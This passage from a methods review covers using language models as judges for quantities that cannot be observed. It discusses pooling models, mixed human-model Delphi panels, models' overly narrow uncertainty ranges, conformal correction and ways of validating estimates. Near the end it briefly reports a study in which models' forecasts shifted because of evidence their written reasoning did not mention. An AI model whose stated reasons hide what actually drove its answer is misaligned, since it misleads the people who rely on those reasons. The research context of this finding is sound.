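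Aitchison and colleagues tried all 101 permitted ways of dividing five forecasts among five models and scored each on 113 questions. The best combination used two forecasts from a model specially trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy by itself, but removing it lowered the combination's score the most, because its forecasts were the least like the others'. The score fell by about 1.7 points on a scale where a constant 50% forecast scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. They picked the best combination on the same questions they used to score it, which inflates its score.

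Two other studies found that mixtures of models did not significantly beat the best single model. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 4,928 mixtures. Combining five models of similar accuracy cut the error by 6.6% compared with teams that each used only one model, but no mixture significantly beat a team made up of the most accurate model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

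However, an analyst usually learns which model is best only after the answers are known, and for a quantity without data they may never be known. The fair comparison for a mixture is therefore a model picked at random, which the mixture will usually beat. Using a mixture also protects against choosing the worst model.

Making one model's answers more varied does not replace using different models. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) distinguishes weakly correlated errors, which improve an average, from mere spread among the estimates, which does not. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature of four models from 0.4 to 1.0, the spread of the answers more than quadrupled, but the error of a team of ten changed by about 1% at most.

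Giving each run different evidence seems more promising. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that agents with separate pieces of evidence revised their forecasts more substantively and herded less than agents given the same material. Separate evidence would also make a logarithmic pool easier to defend, although the analyst would still have to count the models' common background knowledge only once.

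### Discussion narrows the spread

In a Delphi study, the experts' final distributions are often closer together than their first ones, and simulated panels can converge drastically. In Lorenz and Fritz's ransomware exercise, the mediator's summary cut the gap between personas on the same model by about four fifths, to 0.5 percentage points, but left a gap of 4.4 points between the two models. Lorenz and Fritz's measure of spread within a panel fell from 0.73 to 0.55 for the human experts and from 0.49 to 0.19 for Opus 4.1's panel. GPT-5.1's panel hardly disagreed to begin with, and its spread went from 0.10 to 0.08.

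Fortuna and Bertalanič could check whether such convergence brings the answers closer to the truth, because their questions had known answers. After two rounds in which five agents read one another's estimates, the spread had fallen by 93%. For 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five agents gave the same number on at least half of the questions. The shared error, however, had changed by less than 1%. In a separate run, each agent reconsidered only its own earlier answer, which improved accuracy as much as discussion did but increased the spread.

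Lorenz and Fritz therefore consider the first-round spread and the disagreement between base models better signals of uncertainty than the final spread. An analyst who follows their advice would run the panel on more than one model and pool the first-round distributions, or at least publish them beside the final ones. Even these signals are best read as a minimum for the uncertainty, since most personas on both models misread the ransom question in the same way before any discussion.

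Zou and Liu tested a pool that assumes each model has its own bias, so repeated runs reduce only the random part of the error and the spread between models always remains in the result. In a simulation where they supplied the true size of the biases, the pool's 90% intervals contained the true value 90% of the time. When the program had to estimate that size from only two models, with ten draws from each, coverage fell to 68%. No such pool can detect a bias that all the models share.

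### Panels of people and models

When an AI system joins a human panel, the organisers have to decide how much weight to give it. Suppose five people centre on 30% and a language model centres on 60%. If the model counts as one panellist, the average is 35%. If the organisers run the model 20 times and count each run as a panellist, the average is 54%, and the people's share of the weight falls to 20%.

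The correlations suggest a better way to divide the weight. Suppose that all errors are equally large, and that two people's errors correlate at 0.2, as do a person's and a model's. The most accurate weighted average of five people and one model run then gives the run 16.7% of the weight. Twenty runs whose errors correlate at 0.95 would get 17.5% together. One run from each of three vendors, using Spiro's correlation of 0.77 between them, would get about 20% together. A sensible default is therefore to give AI one vote in total, however many runs there are.

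The assumption about people and models is the weakest part of the calculation, since the models learned from what people wrote. Across five topics, Spiro found that the pattern of forecasters' biases before ChatGPT's release correlated at 0.87 with the models' pattern. People could not have copied the models before the release, so the models may have picked up biases that people already had. But five topics are very few, and for questions resolved after the release the correlation was slightly negative. Experts may now ask a chatbot before they answer. Spiro looked for such influence in 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared and found none, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated. Organisers should probably ask experts whether they consulted a model.

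Tests of mixed groups of people and models on questions with known answers have given conflicting results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Abels and Lenaerts in which mixed groups of 2 to 16 did better than groups of only people or only models, because the people's judgments were more varied and the models were individually more accurate. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), which ranked business ventures by their prospects, averaging the best human's ranking with the best model's did worse than using the model's alone. Averaging a strong judge's answers with a weaker judge's pulls the result towards the weaker judge's unless their errors offset each other.

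Performance weights could determine how much a model counts in each case, if it answers the same seed questions as the people. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, tried a version of this on panels of language models only. They set the weights from each model's probabilities on a fifth of the questions in each subject and tested them on the rest. On a hard multiple-choice test, a panel of seven models of mixed quality was right 83.8% of the time with equal weights and 87.8% with performance weights. The best single model reached 88.0%, but it was confidently wrong almost twice as often as the weighted panel. With three strong models of similar quality, performance weights raised accuracy from 86.0% to 88.0%.

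This differs considerably from Cooke's method, because the models chose among listed options instead of giving quantiles and the weights came from a different formula. No published study seems to give a language model a Cooke weight in a panel with human experts. Such a study would need seed questions whose answers became known only after the model was trained, or the model might get a high weight by remembering the answers. Cooke weights would not solve the problem of dependence between panelists either, because the formula scores each panelist separately, so 20 copies of a good model would each receive a good weight. Seed questions can also depend on one another. A common cause can push the true answers to several questions in the same direction, but the calibration score treats them as separate tests, as *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026)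 points out.

Organisers can avoid the question of votes by keeping the AI's answers out of the pool and printing them next to the panel's. Lorenz and Fritz did this in all three of their comparisons, which is how they noticed the ransom problem that an average would have hidden. Gosling's "straw man" expert has a similar purpose. Nobody seems to have tested whether seeing such a comparison makes a human panel's final distribution more accurate. Until somebody does, a separate column is safer because readers can ignore the AI's answers or ask about them, which they can't do once the numbers are combined into one curve.

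If a model will have a vote alongside people, it should answer without seeing their judgments. In a 2024 study by Schoenegger and colleagues, language models' forecasts became 17% to 28% more accurate after the models saw the median human forecast. But a model that has seen the panel's median is no longer a separate source, so giving it a vote would count the people's judgments twice.

A language model could also mediate a human panel without giving an estimate of its own. Lorenz and Fritz's mediator summarised only the reasons of other language models, and no study seems to have tested whether an AI summary of human experts' reasons improves their second-round estimates. This test would be easy to add to an ordinary Delphi study by giving half the panel a facilitator's summary and the other half a model's. Before the summary goes out, the experts could check that it includes their own arguments.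 This check matters most for the expert whose estimate is furthest from the rest.

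## Are language models' stated ranges wide enough, and can they be corrected?

Pooling rules take each source's stated uncertainty as given. Averaging corrects much of human experts' overconfidence, but language models' narrow ranges tend to fall in the same place, so it matters more that each model's range is wide enough. Researchers have measured whether the ranges are wide enough on questions with known answers.

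### Population statistics

Hobor and colleagues report the worst results. They tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, some smaller versions of each, and two older-style models that answer without reasoning first. They drew 400 questions equally from an international personality survey, NHANES, country-level health statistics and Glassdoor job data, and, as in OpenEstimate, calculated the answers from raw data. One question asked what percentage of Germans are extremely high in conscientiousness. The models gave a best estimate and a 95% interval for each question.

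These intervals contained the truth only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5's best estimates were typically off by 23%, and its intervals contained the truth 43% of the time. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were about 90% and 10%.

The question's wording may explain part of the shortfall. The sample question asks for a "95% confidence interval", which is the usual term for the sampling error of a survey. A model that took the term literally would give a narrow range around its guess, as GPT-4o seems to have done with correlations. Hobor and colleagues did not report testing other wordings.

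More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5.2's typical error fell from 71% at low effort to 39% at medium, then barely changed at high. Across models, the ranges widened with more effort, but coverage did not improve significantly. Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner looked best at low effort, but only because they answered fewer, and probably easier, questions. At low effort, DeepSeek-Reasoner gave no valid answer to 89% of the questions because it reached its output limit first.

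Access to web search made the estimates worse overall. In a small trial with 25 questions from each data set, search improved answers only 40% of the time. The typical error rose by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro and by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It fell by half for GPT-5.2, but with so few questions this could be chance. Hobor and colleagues suggest that search disrupts models that already know the subject well. That fits Gemini 3 Pro, whose typical error without search was 16% on the full set of questions, but it hardly fits Sonnet 4.5, whose error was 80%. Alternatively, a search may turn up a published figure for a similar but different group.

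The models also underestimated common health conditions. On the NHANES questions that asked for a percentage, the models' median estimate was 18%, while the median true value was 40%. The models almost always did better than a constant guess of 50% when the true figure was below 20%, but only 58% of the time when it was above 50%. An analyst who asks a model how common a risk factor is should therefore consider that the range may be centred too low as well as too narrow.

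### Asking for more certainty barely changes the range

A well-calibrated model would give a much wider range at 99% than at 90%. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested this with FermiEval, a set of 1,000 rough-estimate questions from a school science competition, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, with answers given as powers of ten. The models' 99% intervals contained the truth only 65% of the time on average, and coverage stayed roughly flat as the requested level rose from 90% to 99.8%. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the truth 63% of the time at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%.

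Epstein and colleagues propose an explanation they call the perception tunnel. In their account, what a model has learned supports a broad distribution, but each answer draws on only a random slice of it, which holds a share β of the probability. If the model gives the central 99% of that slice, its range contains 0.99 × β of the whole distribution. With β = 0.65, coverage would be 59% at the 90% level, 62% at 95% and 64% at 99%, and could not exceed 65%. GPT-4o-mini roughly fits this pattern. But coverage would also stay nearly constant if the model wrote much the same range whatever percentage the prompt named, so the pattern alone does not establish the theory.

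The theory suggests a remedy. For a 90% interval, the analyst asks the model the same question many times, then takes the 5% quantile of the lower limits and the 95% quantile of the upper limits. Epstein and colleagues prove that this recovers the 90% range of the broad distribution if their theory is right. The method cannot correct an error that every run shares.

These models were small and cheap. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested eleven stronger ones on 1,000 questions about figures in the news, such as the size of the 2025 silver shortage. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, and the models could search an archive of about 320,000 articles, none later than August 2025. No model's 90% intervals contained the true figure 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79%, and DeepSeek v3.2 was last with 62%.

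Coverage fell as the quantities grew. For true values between 1 and 10, most models were above 80%, but for values over 100,000 most were below 65% and several below 50%. This matters for risk analysis because annual losses and numbers of attacks are often in the higher range. The gap between stated and actual coverage also grew when Qin and Andriushchenko asked for 95% ranges instead of 80% or 90% ones. More reasoning helped somewhat here, unlike in the tests by Hobor and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% at low effort to 73% at high effort, but GPT-5.1's did not improve.

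### Models released later in 2026

Three studies from October and November 2026 give a mixed picture of newer models and newer tasks.

Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and two smaller models to predict the results of drug trials from the registered plans. The test covered 878 comparisons, such as a drug against a placebo, from 655 trials. Sonnet 5's 90% ranges contained the true result only 70% of the time. Nearly all the results were public before its training ended, so it may have seen some of them, which should have made its ranges look better than they are.

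Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, found much better ranges. She gave six models the public plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked for a mean and several quantiles of each result. The models had no web access, and the papers came out after their training data ended. The test had 1,459 questions from 36 papers, but the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was eligible for only 862 questions from 21 papers. For five of the six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, the 80% ranges contained the published result about 80% of the time.

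*Predictive Credit* (2026) measures how much scientific explanations improve forecasts of experiments. The forecaster's 80% ranges contained the outcome well under 80% of the time, whatever background information it received. They did worst when the outcome differed from zero by at least 0.01, containing it only 24% to 31% of the time.

| | Subject of the questions | Stated level | Share of ranges that contained the truth |
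|---|---|---|---|
| Hobor and colleagues | Population statistics | 95% | 9–44% |
| Epstein and colleagues | Rough estimates | 99% | 65% on average |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Figures in the news | 90% | 62–79% |
| Koyun | Drug trials | 90% | 58–70% |
| *Predictive Credit* | Scientific experiments | 80% | 46–54% |
| Vivalt | Economics studies | 80% | 75–83%, and 65% for GPT-5.1 |

The models may have done so well in Vivalt's test for several reasons, which no experiment has separated. They were newer on average, and the oldest, GPT-5.1, was clearly the worst, but Sonnet 5 is also a 2026 model, which weakens that explanation. The test used 80% ranges, which are easier to get right than 95% ranges because they allow four times as many misses. Vivalt's prompt told the models to allow for both uncertainty about the effect and sampling error, and the study plans worked much like an evidence dossier.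 Most effects in economics trials are also small, so the truth rarely lies far from a cautious guess. Vivalt also had too few papers to rule out a modest shortfall in coverage.

AI agents give intervals that are too narrow even when they have data to analyse. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) gave twelve agents data sets and asked them to estimate the effect of one variable on another, with a 95% interval. Across the group, the intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time on both of the paper's exams. About three quarters of the misses were intervals centred near the true effect but too narrow to include it.

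The width of a model's stated range helps predict the size of its error, even when the range is too narrow. Koyun found that the quarter of Sonnet 5's predictions with the narrowest ranges were off by 3.9 percentage points on average, compared with 9.8 for all its predictions. Vivalt and Qin and Andriushchenko also found larger errors where the ranges were wider. If a model's ranges are too narrow by a fairly constant factor, an analyst can estimate that factor and multiply the widths by it.

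### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed in the 1990s, does this without assuming that the errors follow any particular curve. Hobor and colleagues use a form called split conformal prediction, which keeps the questions that set the correction separate from the questions it is applied to. It works as follows:

1. The analyst collects n calibration questions, which resemble the target question but have known answers. The model gives each one a best estimate ŷ and a range from l to u.
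2. Each question gets a score, the distance between the true answer y and the best estimate, divided by the width of the range: s = |y − ŷ| / (u − l).
3. The analyst sorts the scores from smallest to largest and finds the one at position k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Here α is the share of misses that the analyst will accept, such as 0.05 for a 95% interval. Call this score q.
4. The corrected range for the target question is ŷ ± q × (u − l).

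Suppose there are 30 calibration questions, all about percentages. The table shows four of them.

| Best estimate | Stated range | True answer | Distance | Width | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25 to 35 | 32 | 2 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 7 to 10 | 11 | 3 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 45 to 55 | 68 | 18 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 18 to 23 | 35.5 | 15.5 | 5 | 3.1 |

For a 95% interval, k is 0.95 × 31 = 29.45, which rounds up to 30, so q is the largest of the 30 scores. Suppose this is 3.1, as in the last row. For the target question, the model estimates 12 with a range from 10 to 14, a width of 4. The corrected range is 12 ± (3.1 × 4), or −0.4 to 24.4. A percentage cannot be negative, so the analyst can cut the range off at zero.

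The corrected range is 2 × q times as wide as the stated one, or 6.2 times in this case. Hobor and colleagues report that q was typically between 2 and 5, which by their formula makes the ranges four to ten times as wide, although they describe the widening as two to five times. After the correction, coverage came close to 95% for most combinations of model, effort level and data set.

The difference is large if the range is used as a prior. A normal prior with a 95% interval from 10 to 14 has a standard deviation of 1.0, and one with an interval from −0.4 to 24.4 has a standard deviation of 6.3. When combined with new data, the second prior has about one thirty-eighth of the weight of the first.

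Widening ranges can improve them even when the score penalizes width. Epstein and colleagues used 500 of their questions to fit a similar correction, which extends both ends of the range by a fixed amount, and tested it on the other 500. They scored each range by its width plus a penalty for missing the true value, which grows with the distance of the miss and with the stated confidence, so lower scores are better. The correction cut the score by 25% for the 90% ranges and by 59% for the 99% ranges.

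### How many calibration questions it takes

The position k cannot be larger than the number of scores. With 15 questions and a 95% target, k would be 0.95 × 16 = 15.2, which rounds up to 16, and there is no sixteenth score. The method can then promise 95% only by returning an infinitely wide range. The requirement is

n ≥ (1 − α) / α

which gives 9 questions for a 90% interval, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

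If the target question is of the same kind as the n calibration questions, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so the chance that it is the highest is 1/(n + 1). With 19 calibration questions this is 1 in 20, the 5% that a 95% interval allows, and with 99 it is 1 in 100. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 questions for each model and subject, but 15 can guarantee coverage of at most 15/16, or 93.75%.

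From the minimum of 19 calibration questions up to 38, a 95% correction uses the largest score, so its size depends on a single question. If the worst miss in the example had scored 6.2 instead of 3.1, the corrected range would have been twice as wide. With 39 or more questions, the method can ignore the worst miss. The guarantee is an average over all the sets of calibration questions that the analyst might have drawn, and with 30 questions, about one set in five gives a true coverage below 95%.

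Rare extremes require an impractical number of questions with known answers. An engineer who wants a range that misses only once in a thousand cases needs at least 999.

### The guarantee does not reach a target without data

The method works only if the calibration questions and the target are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the questions is equally probable, so nothing sets the target apart. Hobor and colleagues met this condition by drawing the calibration questions at random from the same data set as the test questions. They did this separately for each subject, using about 30% of the answers each time.

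Nobody can show that this holds for an attack that has never been tried. An analyst could collect 30 attacks with known success rates, but the target differs from them because it was chosen for its lack of data. It may be untried because it is harder or because the technology is new, and either could make the model's error unusually large. Suppose that the errors, relative to the stated widths, follow a normal distribution and are twice as large for untried attacks as for the calibration questions. A corrected 95% range would then contain the truth only 67% of the time.

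In a real case of this kind, Koyun's study included, besides the language models, an ordinary statistical model trained on earlier trials and given conformal 90% ranges. These ranges contained the result 91% of the time on trials like the ones used for calibration, but 87% of the time on trials posted later. When Koyun left out one disease area at a time and then tested on it, coverage ranged from 77% to 95%. For a latent quantity, nobody could check afterwards which of these figures applied.

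Statisticians have relaxed the condition, but each relaxation requires something that is missing here. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) gives more weight to the calibration questions that most resemble the targets. The analyst must know how much more common each kind of question is among the targets, or estimate it from a large set of target questions whose answers are still unknown. Such an estimate is feasible when the targets are thousands of patients, but it is meaningless when the target is a single disaster. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) limits how much coverage can be lost when the condition fails, but the limit depends on how much the probabilities of the data would change if the target swapped places with a calibration question. Nobody can measure that for a target that has not been observed. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*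 (2025) explains that none of these extensions applies if the difference between the target and the calibration questions may be large and of any kind. A weaker guarantee still holds for average coverage over a long stream of forecasts, but it requires outcomes to keep arriving.

### What the correction is still good for

The width of a corrected range can serve as a minimum. If a model's ranges have to be six times as wide to cover known answers in a neighbouring subject, its original range for a harder question in the same field is hard to justify. The corrected range may still be too narrow, so the analyst should describe it as a judgment and not claim guaranteed 95% coverage.

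The correction also shows when a model has little to contribute. With the same q of 3.1, a stated range of 30% to 50% around a best estimate of 40% becomes −22% to 102%, which includes every possible percentage. An analyst who sees that should look for another source. The analyst can also run several models or prompts on the same calibration questions and keep the one with the narrowest corrected ranges, provided that the final correction uses fresh questions.

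The guarantee comes closer to holding when data will arrive too late for the decision, as with long-term cancer survival. Other trials will already have ten-year results, and a language model can answer questions about all of them. Those trials must report after the model's training ended. Treatment may also have improved since the older trials began, but this is a known difference that clinicians can discuss.

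The correction widens the range in both directions without moving its centre. The estimates for the NHANES questions are too low, so the range would have to widen until its upper end reached the truth. An analyst with enough questions could correct the two ends separately, which would extend the range mostly upwards. For a 95% interval, each end can then be allowed to miss only 2.5% of the time, which requires at least 39 calibration questions. Conformal prediction also gives only a range, so the analyst still has to choose a distribution that fits it to obtain a full prior.

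### Remedies that need fewer known answers

Stating the confidence level in the prompt is the easiest improvement. When Qin and Andriushchenko added the 90% target to a prompt that had not specified one, GPT-5.4's coverage rose from 68% to 75% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 67% to 74%. Changing the question format helped less in tests with OpenEstimate. Because coverage falls further short at higher confidence levels, it may be better to ask for an 80% range or for quartiles and have the analyst choose the tails of the distribution separately. The analyst then has to defend those tails, but there was little reason to trust the ones implied by a model's own 99% range.

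Another option is to use the probabilities that a model computes while it writes, as Gong and Castro Fernandez did for correlations. In FermiEval the answer is a single power of ten, so the model's probabilities for its first fragment of text form a distribution over possible answers. Epstein and colleagues took the most probable values until their combined probability reached the requested level. For GPT-4o-mini, this raised coverage from 63% to 85% at the 90% level and from 64% to 90% at the 99% level. The ranges were still too narrow, but the method was quick and needed little computation.

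This method has practical limits. At the 90% level, the combined penalty for wide ranges and misses rose from 27.9 to 33.3, so the gain in coverage did not justify the extra width. Most answers are longer than one fragment of text, which makes the calculation harder. Only one of the three companies whose models Epstein and colleagues compared made enough of the probabilities available. Piskorz and colleagues, who used probes of a model's internal activations, found that the probes lost some calibration on data unlike the data they were trained on.

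Developers could also train models to be better calibrated. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports on models rewarded during training with scoring rules that favour honest probabilities. On 965 new questions, every version trained this way was better calibrated than the original model. The models gave single probabilities, not ranges, but Qin and Andriushchenko suggest using their score for ranges as a reward in the same way. Such training needs many questions with known outcomes, so it is again a matter of judgment whether the improvement would carry over to quantities nobody has observed.

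## How can an estimate be validated when the true value cannot be observed?

Conformal correction works only for questions that resemble others with known answers. Estimates of latent quantities raise the same problem more generally, because an analyst can't check them directly. Lorenz and Fritz therefore ask whether the method behind an estimate fails any test that a reliable method would pass. They reject a method if it is inaccurate on similar quantities that somebody has measured, or if its estimates fail to move in the right direction when the analyst adds or removes relevant evidence. They count agreement with human experts and sensible written reasons only as support, because experts can be wrong too.

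For catastrophic risks, there is no more direct way to validate an estimate, and all the available tests miss some errors. Jackson and colleagues report on a workshop that did not settle which validation standards are good enough when there are no outcomes to check against.

| Test | What a failure can reveal | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Seed questions | Ranges that are too narrow, or estimates that lean one way | Whether the skill carries over to the target question |
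| Proxy tasks | Poor estimates even of a measurable relative of the target | Whether the target is harder than its relatives |
| Response to evidence | An estimate that ignores relevant facts or reacts to irrelevant ones | Whether the level of the estimate is right |
| Rewording | An estimate that depends on the phrasing | Errors that occur under every wording |
| Coherence | At least one wrong answer among several related ones | Answers that are wrong in a consistent way |
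| Agreement with experts | A misread question or a disputed assumption | Mistaken beliefs that experts and models share |
| Later outcomes | A badly wrong estimate, eventually | Rates too low for the available outcomes to test |

### Seed questions for a model that may have read the answers

Seed questions work for people because a specialist knows the field without remembering every figure in it. Hanea and Nane want the questions to require judgment and not just memory, and to have exactly the same format as the questions of interest. They also warn that an evidence dossier containing the answers would invalidate the exercise. A language model's training text is, in effect, an enormous dossier. Questions about published results are a respectable second choice for a human panel, but with a model they may only test whether the paper was in the training text.

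One way round this is to use unpublished data, such as a hospital's records or a company's incident log. Capstick and colleagues did so with their own sensor data from people with dementia. Such data are easy to spoil, though, because a question sent to a commercial service may end up in a later model's training text.

Hanea and Nane prefer to test people on predictions. For a model, the closest equivalent is a result that appears after its training cut-off, the date on which its training text ends. Such results soon stop being useful as tests, since the next model may have been trained on them, and for some models none are available. Lorenz and Fritz used three collections of security tasks as proxies. Two of these appeared after the cut-offs of both GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, but all three appeared before the release of GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, which they also tested.

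Computed subgroup statistics, such as those Renda and colleagues calculated for OpenEstimate, are the easiest to produce in bulk, and most have probably never appeared in print. However, skill at estimating a subgroup's average cholesterol is weak evidence of skill at estimating how often a new kind of attack succeeds.

### What a hundred seed questions can do that ten cannot

Human experts tire, and Cooke's panels typically answered about a dozen seed questions. A language model can answer hundreds, which makes the test much better at distinguishing well-calibrated judges from poorly calibrated ones. Suppose an analyst asks for 90% ranges and accepts a judge if at least 8 of 10 ranges, or at least 85 of 100, contain the true answer. If the questions are independent, the binomial distribution gives the chance of passing.

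| True coverage of the judge's 90% ranges | Passes with at least 8 of 10 | Passes with at least 85 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 96% |
| 80% | 68% | 13% |
| 75% | 53% | 1% |

A judge whose 90% ranges cover only 75% of the answers passes a ten-question test more often than not. If the analyst initially considers 90% and 75% coverage equally likely, a pass on that test raises the probability of 90% coverage only from 50% to 64%. A pass on a hundred-question test would instead raise it to 99%.

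These figures assume that the questions are unrelated, but a hundred questions about the same data set may be related. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* calculates how much information is lost when true answers share a cause, such as a recession that affects every region. In three social-science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions gave only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has a remaining correlation of at least ρ, the effective number of questions for Cooke's calibration score stays below about 3.7/ρ, or about 15 when ρ = 0.25, however many the analyst adds.

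If 100 related questions gave only as much information as 15 independent ones, the comparable pass mark would be 13 out of 15, and the judge with 75% coverage would pass 24% of the time instead of 1%. Ten questions from each of ten unrelated sources are therefore likely to be more informative than a hundred from one source.

### Scalable Delphi's proxy tasks

Proxy tasks should resemble the target more closely than seed questions, which can come from anywhere in a field. Lorenz and Fritz's target was the success rate of attackers who use AI, so they chose published success rates of AI agents on security tasks. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself, for instance by running commands on a computer. BountyBench tests 10 agents on detecting, exploiting and patching flaws in 25 real software systems. Cybench, the collection of puzzles from the workshop described earlier, has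 results for 20 agents. CyberGym tests 23 agents on writing working demonstrations of 1,507 known vulnerabilities.

The researchers hid one success rate at a time and showed the simulated panel the others, along with descriptions of the agents and tasks. Five personas each estimated the hidden rate in a single round, and the panel's answer was the average of their estimates. The researchers then repeated the test without the names and descriptions, so the panel saw only numbers.

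| | BountyBench | Cybench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results to predict | 30 | 20 | 23 |
| Average error from guessing the mean of the other results (percentage points) | 12.3 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| Average error, GPT-5.1 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Average error, Opus 4.1 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Correlation with the true results, GPT-5.1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Correlation with the true results, Opus 4.1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
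| Correlation within one type of task, full information | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Correlation within one type of task, names and descriptions removed | 0.30 | −0.22 | −0.40 |

The panels were far better than a simple average. Two models that anyone can download, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well as the two commercial models, but a third, Llama-4 Maverick, was off by 10.8 points on Cybench.

The stated ranges were much worse than the central estimates. They contained the true result in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as calibrated intervals. This is a serious weakness in an otherwise good result, because a risk model depends on the width of a prior as much as its centre.

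The models' accuracy does not seem to come from remembering the scores. When the researchers asked for each agent's Cybench score without showing any other results, the average error rose to 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1. For agents whose results appeared after the model's cut-off, the errors were 5.3 and 6.7 points, not clearly different from the overall figures, but these groups contained only 11 and 8 agents.

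### Why a hidden score is easier than an untried attack

Much of this accuracy comes from the results that panelists can still see. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 20% of the Cybench tasks, while its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% and the later Claude 4 Opus solved about 38%. A panelist who sees the other two results and knows the order in which the models came out can guess the midpoint and be off by only 8 points, without knowing anything about hacking.

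On BountyBench, much of the panels' correlation with the agents' results comes from differences between types of task. The agents' success rates ranged from 0 to 12.5% for detecting flaws and from 25% to 90% for patching them. Predicting each result from the average for its type gives a correlation of 0.79. When agents are compared only on the same type of task, the panels' correlation falls from about 0.96 to 0.71.

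A latent quantity usually has no measured values on either side of it. Nobody has measured how often criminals succeed with slightly weaker and slightly stronger versions of an AI system that does not exist yet. Defenders also react to an attack, whereas benchmark tasks stay fixed. The panel therefore has to extrapolate, and the proxy tests include only a few cases of extrapolation. The largest deviation on CyberGym occurred where the hidden agent had outperformed every agent the panel could see.

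The analyst can make the proxy task harder and more relevant by hiding the best agents together, or one entire benchmark, so that the panel has to extrapolate beyond the results it sees. Errors on this version would better predict errors on the target, but would probably still understate them.

### Taking evidence away and adding it

Simple arithmetic can produce the negative correlations in the last row of the table, so they do not necessarily mean that the panels had become worse than chance. Suppose that three agents score 10, 20 and 60, and that a panel without any other information guesses each hidden score by averaging the two it can see. It guesses 40 when the hidden score is 10, 35 when it is 20, and 15 when it is 60, so the guesses fall as the hidden scores rise. Cooke objected to leaving out one seed question at a time for much the same reason. The anonymised panels were therefore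 guessing near the middle or following patterns in the numbers.

Most of the improvement came from revealing the agents' names, while descriptions of the benchmark alone barely helped. So the panels drew on what the models had learned in training about each agent. That knowledge is legitimate in this test, but a name could also lead a model to recall a memorised score. Removing the name takes away both, so it cannot show which one helped. Zou and Liu make the same point about hiding the names of features. When they also forbade the answer zero, the models' effects had the right sign 52% of the time, which is about chance. The check in which models had to recall scores without context makes memorisation unlikely for the panels.

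Tests that add evidence also need controls, because a language model's answer changes from run to run. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), a study of how misleading news coverage shifts AI forecasts, ran the same small forecasting model twice on identical material. The two forecasts differed by 6 percentage points on average, and 12% flipped to the other side. The study also gave the model five balanced articles per question as a placebo, since any relevant text might move a forecast.

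The ice-sheet rerun described earlier used neither control. In it, observations that barely departed from the old trend lowered GPT-5.1's estimates considerably, and this result would have passed a test that checked only the direction of the change. An analyst should therefore state beforehand roughly how far a new fact ought to move the estimate, or at least set a maximum.

A reader who wants to know what an estimate rests on has to rerun it without the evidence in question, because the model's written reasons may not reveal that evidence's influence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) removed influential articles from models' briefings and compared the forecasts and the reasoning before and after. In 23% of the cases where the removal had a large effect, the forecast changed but the reasoning did not. The models concealed the influence of fabricated evidence less often, in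 2.9% of cases.

### Rewording and coherence

Some tests need no true values at all. The ransom question showed how much wording can matter, since a clearer version tripled the estimates. Coherence tests are similar, but compare answers to different questions that logic connects. Suppose an analyst asks, in separate chats, how likely an attack is to succeed, how likely it is that the defender has installed a certain security update, and how likely success is with and without it. By the law of total probability,

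P(success) = P(update) × P(success with update) + P(no update) × P(success without update).

If the model gives a 70% chance of the update, a 10% chance of success with it and a 60% chance of success without it, the overall probability of success should be 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 25%. If the model answers 40% when asked directly, at least one of the four figures is wrong.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) applied this test to seven current models. For each question, the model had to infer a hidden fact from short records, such as an inspection log. The paper measured the gap between the direct and the reconstructed answer in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), a scale on which moving from 1% to 2% counts about as much as moving from 33% to 50%. In the example above, the gap is 0.69. The average gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, or less than 2 percentage points. It was 0.37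 for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5.

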